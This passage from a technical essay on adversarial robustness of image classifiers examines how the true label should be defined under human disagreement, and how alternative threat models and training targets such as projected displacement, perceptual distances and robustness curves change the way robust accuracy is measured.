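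Several labels can also be correct at once, as with a photograph of a teddy bear in a cradle. Here f(x) is best understood as a set of acceptable labels, as it is for translations. A vote would be misleading, because a 60% to 40% split between "cradle" and "teddy bear" would not mean that anyone had made a mistake. People would probably all agree if they could give two labels.

In other cases the evidence is too faint to decide the label, as when a scan is too noisy to show a tumour. If f(x) is defined as the physical fact, most readers of the scan can be wrong about it. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) gives the example of DermaMNIST, a set of skin photographs shrunk to a very small size. Shrinking a photograph doesn't change the patient's diagnosis, but it removes details that a viewer needs. The paper still evaluates models against a distribution of labels,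 because it doesn't treat the majority diagnosis as uniquely correct.

An input can be ambiguous in more than one way. The blurred animal was in fact either a cat or a dog, so people also disagree about it because the evidence is faint. Researchers use people's answers because nobody can go back and look at the animal.

### A shift of four points

Suppose that 52% of people call a photograph a cat and 48% call it a dog. A perturbation leads 4% of people to switch from "cat" to "dog", so the shares become 48% and 52%. The table shows the verdict on two models that both answer "cat" for the original photograph. Only one of them changes its answer for the perturbed version.

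| Meaning of f | Correct answer before and after | Model that keeps "cat" | Model that switches to "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | "Cat", then "dog" | Wrong | Right |
| Set of acceptable labels | "Cat" or "dog", both times | Right | Right |
| Distribution | 52% cat, then 48% cat | Agrees with 48% of people | Agrees with 52% of people |
| Physical fact (the animal was a cat) | "Cat", both times | Right | Wrong |

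If the stored label is "cat", standard robust accuracy counts the switch as an error. This agrees with the last row, contradicts the first, and greatly overstates the difference in the third.

When a model gives probabilities, researchers can use cross-entropy to measure how well they fit the distribution of people's answers. Cross-entropy is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each person's answer, so lower is better. A model that reports 52% cat and 48% dog for both versions scores 0.692 on the original and 0.696 on the altered photograph. One that reports 99% cat both times scores 2.22 and then 2.40, so its overconfidence raises its score much more than the attack does.

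The majority label can also miss a much larger change, as in the earlier example of the lizard that only 40% of people still recognised.

Close votes are hard to measure. If the true share for "cat" is 52%, a random sample of 51 people will have a majority for "dog" about 39% of the time. To distinguish a shift of four percentage points from chance, researchers would need roughly 1,200 people for each version of the photograph. Shifts of about this size are realistic, since Veerabadran and colleagues found biases of a few points, though in a different task.

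### How often people disagree about CIFAR-10

Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, collected people's labels for all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test photographs, which researchers also attack to measure robust accuracy. The resulting dataset, CIFAR-10H, contains 511,400 judgements, with between 47 and 63 per image and an average of about 51. The 2,571 participants each classified 200 images by clicking one of the ten class names, with no time limit. The researchers used obvious images as attention checks and removed 14 participants who did badly on them.

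The share of images with real disagreement depends on the cutoff. Singh and Pakrashi (2026), in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, found unanimous answers for only 35.7% of the images, so 64.3% had at least one dissenting vote. Peterson and colleagues found that most of the uncertainty came from about 30% of the images. *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* (2022) used a stricter cutoff, based on how evenly the votes were spread, and identified 886 images, or about 9%.

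The 64.3% is a poor measure of ambiguity because one careless click breaks unanimity. If each person mislabeled a random 2% of clear images, only about 36% of those images would receive 51 matching answers, close to the unanimous share that Singh and Pakrashi counted. The 30% and 9% figures are more informative, but they apply to 32-by-32-pixel photographs. Peterson and colleagues chose CIFAR-10 partly because its low resolution makes people's answers vary, and they noted that people make few errors on sharp pictures with non-overlapping classes.

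### Copied labels as noise in training

Adversarial training gives each attacked image the label of its original, with full confidence. In *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, Dong, Liu and Shang (2021) argued that this puts wrong labels into the training data. They took f to be a distribution, P(Y | x), and treated an image's true label as a random draw from it. An attack shifts the distribution, but the copied label doesn't reflect the shift.

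Suppose that everyone would label a group of original photographs "frog", but only 90% of people would do so after the attack. If people labelled the attacked versions afresh, one in ten would get another label. All of them are labelled "frog" in the training data, so by this definition about 10% of the labels are wrong. If f is the majority label, none are wrong. The labels are noisy only if the distribution of people's labels matters, though training a model to be fully confident in "frog" does get that distribution wrong.

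For an ideal attacker who knows the true distribution, Dong and colleagues proved a lower bound on the share of wrong labels, leaving aside a term for sampling error:

label noise ≥ (ε/2)(1 − q)(σₘ/L) − (ε²/4)σ_M.

Here q is the average probability that the true distribution gives to the label in the data set. L limits how fast that probability can change with the image, and σₘ and σ_M limit how sharply it curves. For small budgets, the bound grows with ε and with 1 − q, the amount of ambiguity in the original data. If every original image were unambiguous, q would be 1 and the bound would guarantee nothing.

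They used this to explain robust overfitting, in which a model's robust accuracy on test images peaks and then falls as adversarial training continues. Label noise is known to cause overfitting in ordinary training. To isolate its effect, they attacked 5,000 CIFAR-10 training images once, kept the original labels, and trained a network on this fixed set in the ordinary way. The network clearly overfitted when the attack budget was 16/255. It didn't overfit on unaltered images, or on images with random noise of up to 80/255, a level they chose to produce a similar test error. In adversarial training itself, overfitting faded when they reduced the budget or kept only the training images that a group of models classified most confidently.

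This pattern fits the explanation, but nobody asked people to label the attacked images. Unlike random noise, an attack adds patterns associated with another class, and a network may learn from these even if people would label the images as they did before. The experiment can't distinguish between these two possibilities.

Dong and colleagues then changed the labels. They adversarially trained one network, and trained a second on labels that mixed the first network's predicted probabilities for each attacked image with the original label. A program adjusted how strongly to soften the probabilities and how much weight to give each part. On CIFAR-10, it chose 80% prediction and 20% original label. The table shows robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, at the best point in training and at the end.

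| Collection | Copied labels, best | Copied labels, end | Softened labels, best | Softened labels, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 47.35% | 41.42% | 49.05% | 48.80% |
| CIFAR-100 | 24.79% | 19.75% | 26.36% | 26.24% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 17.20% | 15.40% | 18.29% | 18.39% |

Softened labels nearly eliminated the decline but improved the best result by less than two points. The test also counted the original label as correct, so these scores depend on the assumption the paper disputes.

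It is less clear whether the first network's probabilities resemble people's answers. The paper proves that these probabilities approach the true distribution under certain conditions, but the error bound is useful only if many training images lie close together. Photographs are usually far apart compared with a perturbation budget of 8/255. If none has close neighbours, the bound exceeds 1, the largest possible error.

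Later methods also replace the copied label. *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (2023) uses a network's own predictions to imitate variation among human labellers. *Soften to Defend* (2024) does something similar and warns that spreading some probability evenly over the other classes can harm robustness, because some classes are more easily confused than others. A frog may look like a deer but nothing like a truck. *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (2024) splits each attacked image's label between its original class and an added dummy class. When the researchers gave the whole label to one class, the network did very well against the attack used in training but collapsed under AutoAttack.

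*Improving Adversarial Robust Fairness via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2023) gave hard classes sharper labels than easy ones. Robust accuracy on the two worst classes rose from 24.2% to 30.2% and from 30.9% to 39.1%, while the average over all classes hardly changed. This is surprising if the hardest classes are the most ambiguous, because they should then need the softest labels. Softening can evidently help or hurt a class for reasons unrelated to what people see, so a higher score doesn't show that the new labels are closer to the truth.

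Peterson and colleagues trained networks on the distribution of labels people gave each image, without adversarial training. Against the fast gradient sign method at 4/255, accuracy was higher than with single labels for five of eight networks, lower for two and unchanged for one. The largest gain was 12 points. A stronger attack, projected gradient descent, reduced accuracy to 1% with human distributions and 0% with single labels. The human labels described the unaltered photographs, so the experiment did not test whether attacks change people's answers.

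### A faint signal in CT scans

A higher radiation dose makes a CT scan clearer but can harm the patient, so hospitals want the lowest dose at which readers can still find what they need. A model observer is a program that imitates those readers, so researchers can compare many settings without having people read scans for each one. *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* describes attacks on a model observer whose task is to detect and locate faint objects.

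The scans show a plastic test block, called a phantom, with cylindrical inserts 3 to 7 millimetres across. The inserts have low contrast, 45 or 55 Hounsfield units on the CT density scale, where air and water are 1,000 units apart. People rated each scan from 0 (no insert) to 3 (certainly an insert) and, if they thought they saw an insert, pointed to its centre. The network learned to reproduce both the rating and the location from 30,000 images.

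The study states the invariance condition as h(x) = h(x_adv), where h is the rating and position that people would report and corresponds to the target function f. If f were the physical fact, the condition would always hold, because editing an image file can't move a cylinder inside a plastic block. But an attack could then erase every trace of the insert from the image, and the network would be wrong for missing something that no reader could find. When f is people's answers, the condition is a factual claim that could be false. For example, a perturbation that strengthens a faint smudge might lead a reader to raise the rating from 1 to 2.

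One of the two attacks, the fast gradient sign method, changed the network's rating in up to about 75% of cases for budgets ε between roughly 0.002 and 0.05 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1. It succeeded against the position about 25% of the time at small budgets and 42% at moderate ones. The other attack, by Carlini and Wagner, has no fixed budget and searches for the smallest ℓ2 change that works. It succeeded 52% of the time against the rating and 55% against the position.

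Adversarial training greatly reduced these figures. Fast gradient attacks on the rating almost never succeeded at budgets up to about 0.01, but they still succeeded about 60% of the time near 0.1. The Carlini–Wagner attack's success rate fell to 7%, or to 13% when the training also covered attacks on the position. The network performed as well as before on unaltered scans.

The researchers call the changes visually imperceptible but report no test in which people read the attacked scans. The claim is convincing at the smallest budgets, because a change of 0.001 is about a quarter of one brightness step in an ordinary image file, and most displays couldn't show it. At 0.05 the change is nearly 13 steps, more than the eight that most of Redgrave and Czajka's participants noticed in photographs of birds. Grain in a CT scan may hide a change of that size, but it may also hide the insert. If the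 pixel scale covered a range of 1,000 Hounsfield units, 0.05 would be 50 units, about the contrast of the insert.

The researchers compared 93 statistical features in 723 pairs of original and attacked scans, with the fast gradient attack set to a small budget of 0.001. Overall brightness barely changed, but one measure of texture rose by about 35% in successful fast gradient attacks on the rating. They interpreted this as a sign that the model relies on patterns people can't see. The statistics alone can't confirm that, because they don't show how a person would rate the scans.

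An experiment with readers would be feasible. In *Patient Exposure Optimisation Through Task-Based Assessment of a New Model-Based Iterative Reconstruction Technique*, Ott, Ba and colleagues (2016) had three people do forced-choice tests on phantom scans at four dose levels and measured the percentage of correct answers. The same test with original and attacked scans would show whether an attack had made the insert harder to find. To check the condition that the CT study states, the original readers would also have to rate the attacked scans on the same scale of 0 to 3. They would have to rate some unaltered scans twice as well, because a reader might give the same faint insert a 1 one day and a 2 the next without any attack.

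### Leaving ambiguous inputs out

Researchers can remove ambiguous inputs before they start, as Fazlija and colleagues did with photographs of several objects. Suppose the majority answer is the label, and an attack can change the answers of at most a share δ of people. The leading label then loses at most δ and the runner-up gains at most δ, so the majority can't flip if the lead is more than 2δ. With δ at four points, researchers would keep a photograph that splits people 55 to 45 and remove one that splits them 52 to 48.

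δ depends on the attack and isn't known in advance. Bartoldson and colleagues found that an attack can make a clear photograph ambiguous, so screening the original images isn't enough. Screening also makes the test easier than real use, which will still include blurred animals and faint tumours. It also matters whether people or models do the screening, because the images that are hard for models often differ from those that are hard for people. Dong and colleagues, for example, reduced overfitting by keeping images that were easy for models.

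### Scoring against a distribution

Comparing a model with the full distribution of human answers keeps ambiguous inputs in the test and removes the sudden flip at 50%. It can also reveal differences that don't show up with single labels. Peterson and colleagues fine-tuned a VGG network once with single labels and once with human distributions. On held-out images, the two versions had nearly the same cross-entropy against single labels, 0.20 and 0.21. Against people's answers, the version trained on single labels scored 0.54 and the other scored 0.34.

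Collecting label distributions for attacked images means labelling them again, with many answers per image instead of one. For CIFAR-10H, the researchers paid each participant $1.50, or about $3,900 in all. Copying the distribution from the original image avoids this cost but requires a stronger assumption than the usual one, since P(Y | x) has to stay the same for every label. That will rarely be exactly true, but the resulting error is limited. If the attack changed the answers of four people in a hundred, the copied distribution is wrong by at most four percentage points, whereas a copied majority label may be entirely wrong.

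A distribution of votes is still a poor target when the question has a factual answer. If 70% of readers miss a tumour, a model that reports a 30% chance of a tumour matches their votes and scores better than one that correctly reports 95%.

### Letting the model abstain

A model that may decline to answer needs a rule for when to do so. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0.3 for abstaining. If 52% of people say "cat", answering "cat" has an expected penalty of 0.48, so abstaining is better. Abstaining is still the best response after the four-point shift. Answering is better only when more than 70% of people agree. This creates a new border at 70%, which a perturbation can also cross, but crossing it makes little difference because answering and abstaining have about the same expected penalty there.

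The model isn't given the votes, so ambiguity has to be estimated from the model's confidence. Singh and Pakrashi tested whether that works with eight networks on CIFAR-10H and on FER+, a collection of faces each labelled by emotion by up to ten people. A single network's uncertainty correlated only weakly to moderately with human disagreement (rank correlations of 0.24 to 0.55, where 1 is a perfect match). Measuring disagreement among the eight networks helped only modestly.

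They also reported that all eight networks agreed on 50.4% of the CIFAR-10H images while people were divided. That figure exaggerates the problem, because it compares votes from eight networks with votes from about 51 people per image. If every voter, human or network, dissented at random 2% of the time, about 55% of the images would show this pattern even if none were ambiguous.

The comparison on FER+ is fairer because the numbers of votes are similar. People disagreed about 2,571 of the 3,572 test faces, and the networks all gave the same label to 1,195 of those. A system that abstained whenever the networks disagreed would have labeled 46% of the faces that people disagreed about and abstained on 19% of the faces that people agreed about.

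These images were unaltered, but an attacker could also perturb an image to change the model's confidence, making it sure about an ambiguous image or unsure about a clear one. A robustness test therefore has to specify whether abstaining on an attacked but clear image counts as a failure. If abstaining never counts as a failure, a model that always abstains gets a perfect score.

Abstaining is most useful when someone can then obtain better evidence. A hospital can repeat a faint scan at a higher dose, but a second opinion on a 32-pixel photograph that splits people 52 to 48 would not settle the label. For the teddy bear in the cradle, the model should give both labels.

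## Threat models designed to follow the true label

Even when everyone agrees on f(x), a norm ball treats all inputs and directions alike, so it can include changes that alter the true label and exclude larger changes that preserve it. Researchers have tried to fix this by letting the budget depend on the input, the direction of the change or a learned measure of similarity. Others keep the norm but change the training target or report results for many budgets.

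### Budgets that vary by input

The simplest alternative keeps the norm but lets the radius vary between inputs. *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* (2021) illustrates the problem with a fixed radius using two points, A and B, that lie close together on opposite sides of a border, and a third, C, that lies far from it. With a large radius, the balls around A and B overlap, so no classifier can be accurate and robust at both. A small radius avoids the overlap but needlessly reduces protection at C. The paper's goal is therefore the most robust classifier that is still as accurate as the Bayes optimal classifier, which picks the most likely label for every input.

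*On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* (2021) defines a loss based on a similar idea. For each input x, it uses the largest ball around x on which a particular Bayes optimal classifier predicts a single label. A model fails at x if it misclassifies x or if its prediction changes anywhere in that ball. That Bayes optimal classifier can therefore fail only by misclassifying x, so the robustness requirement doesn't increase its loss.

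In the earlier example on the line, where the true label changes at 0, this rule gives an input of 0.06 a radius of 0.06 and an input of 0.5 a radius of 0.5. The perfect classifier scores 0%, compared with 10% under the fixed budget of 0.1. But the classifier with its threshold at 0.05 scores 50%, because the ball around every positive input reaches down to 0 and so includes points that the classifier labels negative. The classifier that always answers "positive" also scores 50%. The loss is therefore lower for the perfect classifier than for the other two, but it is the same for a slightly misplaced threshold as for a useless model.

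In practice, nobody has the reference classifier. The paper notes that its loss therefore can't straightforwardly be estimated from data, and proposes a substitute loss that can be.

*Instance adaptive adversarial training* (2019) gives each training photograph its own perturbation budget. It reports that the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 is too large for some images, which lowers accuracy, and smaller than it needs to be for others. Using individual budgets improved the trade-off between robustness and accuracy on unaltered images.

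*Adaptive Certified Training* (2023) uses a computable radius, the largest within which researchers can prove that the model's answer stays constant, up to a fixed limit chosen on perceptual grounds. Like any certificate, this radius describes the model h. Only the limit relates to the true labeling function f, and it is again the same for every input.

Addepalli and colleagues suggested using contrast, a property of the image itself, which would avoid this dependence on the model. In the CIFAR-10 and house-number images they inspected, attacks with large budgets changed the apparent class of low-contrast images but left high-contrast ones recognisable. This makes sense for an ℓ∞ budget, because an added edge of fixed strength stands out more among faint edges than among strong ones. They presented the link to contrast as a hypothesis supported by examples and did not run a study with human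 viewers.

### Projected displacement: budgets that vary by direction

Even with a separate radius for each input, a step towards the boundary where the true label changes counts the same as an equally long step away from it. Muthukumar and colleagues proposed projected displacement, a threat model that also takes the perturbation's direction into account. They call a perturbation unsafe if it changes the true label and safe otherwise.

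The exact version assumes that f is known. From an input x, a direction u (a vector of length 1) is unsafe if moving far enough along it changes the true label. Let g(x, u) be the distance one can travel from x along u before leaving the original class. For a perturbation β, the inner product ⟨β, u⟩ measures how far β moves in the direction u. Dividing by g(x, u) expresses that movement as a fraction of the distance to the border, and the score is the largest such fraction:

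d(x, β) = max over unsafe u of max(⟨β, u⟩, 0) / g(x, u).

The inner maximum replaces negative values with 0, so moving away from a border doesn't count as a threat. (The paper uses a supremum, since there may be infinitely many unsafe directions.)

A score of 1 is the natural limit. Suppose that β changes the true label. Then β points in some unsafe direction u, and its length is greater than g(x, u), because it has left the original class. Along that direction alone, the fraction is greater than 1, so the score is too. No perturbation with a score of 1 or less can change the true label. (The paper assumes away inputs that lie exactly on a border.)

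The perfect classifier is therefore always robust up to a score of 1, and any classifier that isn't robust up to that score must misclassify some input. Neither has to be true under a norm ball. For example, the perfect classifier on the line had a corrupted-instance risk of 10%.

### Three equal steps with different scores

Suppose that inputs are points in a plane, x is at (0, 0), and the true label changes at the vertical line one unit to the right. Along a direction at an angle θ above the horizontal, the border is 1/cos θ away. A perturbation β = (a, b) moves a cos θ + b sin θ in that direction, so the fraction is

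cos θ × (a cos θ + b sin θ).

Its largest value over all directions that reach the border is

d = (a + √(a² + b²)) / 2.

The table applies this formula to four steps, three of them equally long.

| Step | Length | Score | True label afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 to the right | 1.2 | 1.2 | Changed |
| 1.2 upwards | 1.2 | 0.6 | Same |
| 1.2 to the left | 1.2 | 0 | Same |
| 3 upwards | 3 | 1.5 | Same |

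Projected displacement, with its limit of 1, allows the second and third steps but not the first, which no ℓ2 budget can do. The upward step scores above 0 because it has a component up and to the right, towards a more distant part of the border.

Every perturbation within the limit is safe, but the last row shows that even the exact version excludes some safe ones. A long step parallel to the border never changes the label, but its score grows with its length and eventually passes the limit of 1.

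### Replacing the border with training images

For photographs, nobody knows where the border is, so Muthukumar and colleagues estimate it from training images. They store 50 varied images of each class. For a photograph x, they treat the direction from x to each stored image of another class as unsafe, and assume the border lies halfway to that image. The halfway point is a guess, but the full distance would certainly be too large, since the label must change somewhere before the other image.

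In the plane, suppose the only stored point of the other class is at (3, 0). The estimated border is then at 1.5, so the step of 1.2 to the right scores 0.8 and is wrongly allowed. If the stored point is at (1.5, 0), the estimated border is at 0.75, and a harmless step of 0.9 scores 1.2. In both cases, a vertical step of any length scores 0 because it is at right angles to the only stored direction.

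That last problem is much worse for photographs. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so each photograph has 999 × 50 = 49,950 stored directions. An image 224 pixels square has 150,528 values, which leaves at least 100,578 independent directions in which a perturbation of any size scores 0.

The estimate does make the threat model practical. Each stored image sets one straight boundary that the perturbation may not cross, so the permitted set is convex, and a program can efficiently move a perturbation from outside the set back into it. The threat model therefore works with existing gradient attacks, and it requires no trained network or human ratings of similarity.

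### What the ImageNet experiments measured

Muthukumar and colleagues tested whether the score separates safe changes from unsafe ones. They applied 30 kinds of corruption, such as blur, noise and fog, at five strengths each to 5,000 photographs, and counted all of these changes as safe. For unsafe changes, they replaced one photograph with another from a different class. They compared projected displacement with the ℓ∞ norm and with DreamSim, a neural network distance tuned to people's judgements of similarity.

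They set the limits at roughly half the average score of an unsafe change: 1 for projected displacement, 0.5 for ℓ∞ and 0.25 for DreamSim. The table gives all three scores for one photograph of a lionfish, with each corruption at the strongest setting used in the experiment. In every row but the first, a score above the limit is an error.

| Change | ℓ∞ (limit 0.5) | DreamSim (limit 0.25) | Projected displacement (limit 1) |
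|---|---|---|---|
| Different class | 0.90 | 0.64 | 3.30 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.88 | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| Motion blur | 0.66 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| JPEG compression | 0.51 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Brightness | 0.47 | 0.20 | 1.41 |
| Fog | 0.61 | 0.49 | 1.87 |
| Snow | 0.82 | 0.53 | 2.53 |

Projected displacement does well on noise and blur, where the ℓ∞ norm fails. Noise points in no particular direction, so very little of it points towards any stored photograph. Brightening a picture of a lionfish probably scores highly because it moves every pixel towards the values in paler photographs, even though the picture still shows a lionfish. For strong weather effects, the paper suggests that the high scores are reasonable because most of the signal is gone. This is hard to reconcile with counting the same images as safe, and no viewers checked whether the labels still applied.

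The test is easy because its unsafe changes, which swap in a whole new photograph, are very large. Small unsafe changes are harder for f. For example, Tramèr and colleagues turned a goldfinch into a pineapple with a change of ℓ2 size 19. A perturbation's score is at most its ℓ2 size divided by half the distance to the nearest stored image of another class. Two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart, so the pineapple edit would score at most about 0.3, or 0.6 if the nearest stored image were only half that far away. It could score above 1 only if a stored image of another class were within 38 of the original. Projected displacement would therefore probably rate the edit as safe, along with the changes of size 30 that made people see a new animal in the experiments of Gaziv and colleagues.

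Muthukumar and colleagues also tested six robust ImageNet models from RobustBench. They generated attacks with an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255 and moved each perturbation into the set permitted by projected displacement. Three of the results appear below.

| Model | Robust accuracy, ℓ∞ only | With projected displacement as well |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L | 25% | 32% |
| ViT-S-ConvStem | 5% | 13% |
| XCiT-L12 | 4% | 17% |

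They read the general rise as a sign that the new limit had removed unsafe perturbations. But adding a second restriction can never lower a model's true robust accuracy, so a rise alone is weak evidence. Their notation also uses the same number for both limits, which would put the new limit at 16/255, or about 0.06, far below the score of 1 at which the label might change. A limit of 1 would have excluded almost nothing, because an ℓ∞ change of 16/255 has an ℓ2 size of at most 24 and would usually score below 0.4. Most of the excluded perturbations were therefore probably safe by the threat model's own measure.

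The attack also didn't search the new set for the most damaging perturbation. It found a perturbation for the ℓ∞ ball and then altered it, which can miss real weaknesses. The paper acknowledges that attacks adapted to the threat model often give lower, more accurate figures.

Extra information about the task can improve the score. One variant counts only pixels inside a mask that marks the object. This lowered the score from 1.4 to 0 for a change confined to the background and raised it from 0.68 to 1.78 for a change confined to the object. Another variant gives higher scores to changes towards similar classes, so a model need not be as stable between two breeds of hound as between a hound and a fire truck. On the six RobustBench models, both variants gave nearly the same accuracy as the basic version.

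### Learned perceptual distances

Projected displacement still compares images pixel by pixel. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, compared them inside a neural network instead, using an existing distance called LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity). A program passes both images through an image classifier and records the internal activations, the numbers that each layer passes on. At every position in a layer, it scales the activations to length 1, so only their relative sizes matter, and it then adjusts for the size of the layer. With all the results for an image x collected in one long vector φ(x), the distance is

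d(x, x') = ‖φ(x) − φ(x')‖₂.

The same paper checked this distance against human judgments. Online participants saw a photograph and an attacked version for one second each, with a quarter of a second in between, and answered "same" or "different". The study covered seven attacks at three strengths each. With activations from AlexNet, the average distance for an attack had a correlation of 0.94 with how often people noticed it. Even with an untrained network, the distance did better than the ℓ2 norm.

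The correlation is between averages for whole attacks, so it doesn't show how well the distance works for a single image.

Laidlaw and colleagues then trained models against attacks limited by this distance. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The five attacks are ℓ∞, ℓ2, JPEG-style changes, small distortions of shape, and recolouring. In the third row, the network being trained also measured the distance, and in the fourth, a separate AlexNet did.

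| Training | Unaltered | ℓ∞ attack | All five attacks | New perceptual attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 81.7% | 55.7% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| ℓ2 | 75.3% | 46.1% | 12.3% | 0.5% |
| Perceptual, own network | 72.6% | 45.0% | 32.5% | 2.4% |
| Perceptual, AlexNet | 75.7% | 46.8% | 25.5% | 1.6% |

The fourth column counts a photograph only if the model withstands all five attacks. Perceptual training more than doubled the best result from norm-based training, although it used none of the five attacks. It somewhat reduced accuracy on unaltered images and against the ℓ∞ attack. No model withstood the strongest attack limited by the perceptual distance.

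Measuring similarity with a neural network is circular, because adversarial examples fool such networks. Muthukumar and colleagues point out that all neural perceptual distances are vulnerable to attack. The tiny changes that Szegedy and colleagues made to photographs must have altered AlexNet's later activations considerably, since they changed its answer. A distance based on such activations could therefore be large for an invisible change, which would exclude that change from the test.

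The opposite mistake, measuring a small distance when the true label has changed, is worse for f. If a network hardly responds to the detail that separates two classes, changing that detail barely changes its activations, so the measured distance is small. Adversarial training then teaches the model to keep the old label. When the distance is computed from the model's own activations, its blind spots influence which changes it learns to ignore. Using a separate network breaks this loop, but that network also has blind spots.

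Addepalli and colleagues ran into a related problem. They found that LPIPS with an ordinary AlexNet couldn't separate attacked images that kept their apparent class from those that didn't, while LPIPS with an adversarially trained network could. AlexNet had worked best in the study by Laidlaw and colleagues, but that study tested whether people noticed a change, and a distance that predicts this well can still be a poor guide to the label. The lemma of Tramèr and colleagues implies that a distance perfectly aligned with the true label would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier.

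### Changing the training target at large budgets

Addepalli and colleagues kept the ℓ∞ ball as the permitted set and accepted that some images in it have a new label. Their ideal model would give the original label to perturbed images that people still label that way, and the new label to those that people now label differently. They set no requirement for images that people can't label.

Their method, oracle-aligned adversarial training, increases the budget gradually. Up to 12/255, three-quarters of the final budget of 16/255, it trains the model to respond to the attacked image as it does to the original. Beyond that, it alternates between two kinds of attack. One has a penalty for LPIPS distance, which is meant to preserve the label, and the model again learns to match its response to the original. The other has no penalty and may change the label, so the target becomes a mixture,

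α h(x) + (1 − α) h(x + β'),

where h stands for the model's predicted probabilities and β' is an attack with a budget at least as large as 16/255. If the more heavily altered frog looks to the model like a deer, the target includes some "deer".

The table compares the method with AWP, the strongest earlier method tested, using the same small network on CIFAR-10. "Gradient-free" refers to two attacks that work by trial and error. The researchers considered these attacks less likely to change what people see.

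| Method | Unaltered | AutoAttack, 8/255 | Gradient-free, 16/255 | AutoAttack, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWP | 80.5% | 49.9% | 27.2% | 19.2% |
| Oracle-aligned | 80.2% | 50.9% | 29.6% | 22.1% |

The gains are modest, and they were similar in larger networks. Such a method is also hard to judge by robust accuracy, the usual score. Removing both the LPIPS penalty and the mixed target lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 80.2% to 77.2%, but raised robust accuracy against a gradient attack at 16/255 from 22.7% to 24.9%. If some of those attacked images no longer show the original class, part of the rise comes from counting outdated labels as correct. The rise was smaller against a gradient-free attack, from 31.2% to 32.0%, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

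The method uses the model's own predictions in place of f, so if the model still predicts the old label after the object has changed, the target will keep that label too. The method also treats everything up to 12/255 as imperceptible, although Bartoldson and colleagues found that people could no longer recognise some CIFAR-10 photographs attacked at 8/255. Those photographs came from an attack on a much more robust model, which may explain why the earlier team's examples at 8/255 looked harmless.

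### Reporting accuracy at every budget

If no single ε is right, a paper can report results for all of them. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) advocated the robustness–perturbation curve, which plots robust accuracy against ε. To draw it, they search for the smallest perturbation that makes the model misclassify each test image. The curve's height at ε is the share of images for which that perturbation is larger than ε. As with any attack, a weak search can only overstate the model's robustness.

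They applied this to 20 defended models for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, using several norms. They also ranked the models by AutoAttack at a range of budgets, and the order depended heavily on the budget. Under the ℓ2 norm, 17 of the CIFAR-10 models moved at least five places across the range. Under the ℓ∞ norm, all 10 ImageNet models moved at least two places.

The proposed Defense Optimality Index ranks models without requiring a choice of ε. It divides the area under a model's curve by the area under an ideal curve, which uses the most resistant model in the pool for each image. On CIFAR-10 under the ℓ∞ norm, the model with the highest index (87.7%) had 66.7% robust accuracy at the usual budget of 8/255, slightly below the next two models, which had 67.9% and 67.8%.

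The index makes the problem with f worse, because it counts the original label as correct at every budget until the ideal curve reaches zero. On the line, the perfect classifier's robust accuracy is 1 − ε, since inputs within ε of the border fail, so the area under its curve from 0 to 1 is 0.5. A classifier that always answers "positive" has the same area, because it scores 50% at every budget. If the range extended beyond 1, the constant classifier would have the larger area.

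The curve itself doesn't have this problem, because readers can ignore the part where they no longer trust the labels. They need a way to tell where that part begins. Borji suggested plotting a second curve that shows how human accuracy falls as the perturbation grows. If people still do well at a perturbation size where a model fails, the model is missing something visible in the image, but if people fail too, the image may no longer support its label.

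Borji's curves were hypothetical sketches, and measuring real ones requires choosing an attack. The figures from Bartoldson and colleagues give one point on each curve at 8/255, but both points use perturbations from an attack on the model. A fair human curve would need perturbations designed to mislead people. Where f is a physical fact, as with a tumour in a faint scan, the human curve would measure only how hard the task is.

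### The case for a fixed norm ball

All these alternatives make the test depend on something besides the image and the perturbation, such as a set of stored photographs, a particular network or a reference classifier. A norm depends on none of these, so anyone can check with simple arithmetic whether a perturbation is within 8/255, and will get the same answer in ten years. RobustBench can therefore compare models trained by different teams with different methods. If the distance came from a network, replacing that network would change which attacks were allowed, and old scores could not be compared with new ones.

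Norm balls also make it easier to prove that a model is robust. An ℓ∞ budget confines each pixel value to a known interval. *Adaptive Certified Training* uses interval bound propagation, which carries these intervals through the network layer by layer to find a range for each output score. If the original class's range lies entirely above every other class's range, no perturbation within the budget can change the prediction. The set of images within a given LPIPS distance has no such simple description.

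The most important argument for norm balls is that an error inside a very small ball is still an error. If a change of one brightness step makes a model classify a panda as a gibbon, the model would still be wrong under a better theory of similarity. Critics of norm balls largely accept this. Addepalli and colleagues call small norm-bounded attacks a "crucial subset" of adversarial attacks, and Muthukumar and colleagues call the norm a natural starting point.

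This defence requires ε to be smaller than ε*(x) for nearly every test input x. As in the study of digits, ε*(x) is the distance from x to the nearest input with a different true label. Let p be the share of inputs for which ε*(x) is no larger than ε. For the other inputs, f is constant throughout the ball, so comparing the model's answer with f(x) is the same as comparing it with f(x'). The corrupted-instance risk and the error-region risk therefore can't differ by more than p. On the line, with ε = 0.1, p is 10%, and the two risks differed by 10, 2.5 and 5 percentage points for the three classifiers.

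A comparison of two models can be off by 2p, because one model's measured risk could be too high by p and the other's too low by p. A lead is therefore certain to be real only if it exceeds 2p. The top model on RobustBench leads MeanSparse by 0.61 points, so p would have to be below about 0.3%, or 30 of the 10,000 test photographs, for that lead to be certain. Bartoldson and colleagues found roughly 284 deceptive images at 8/255. If the originals were clear, p is at least 2.8%, and only leads of more than 5.7 points are certain to be real. Smaller leads may well be real too, but we can't confirm them from the norm-ball score.

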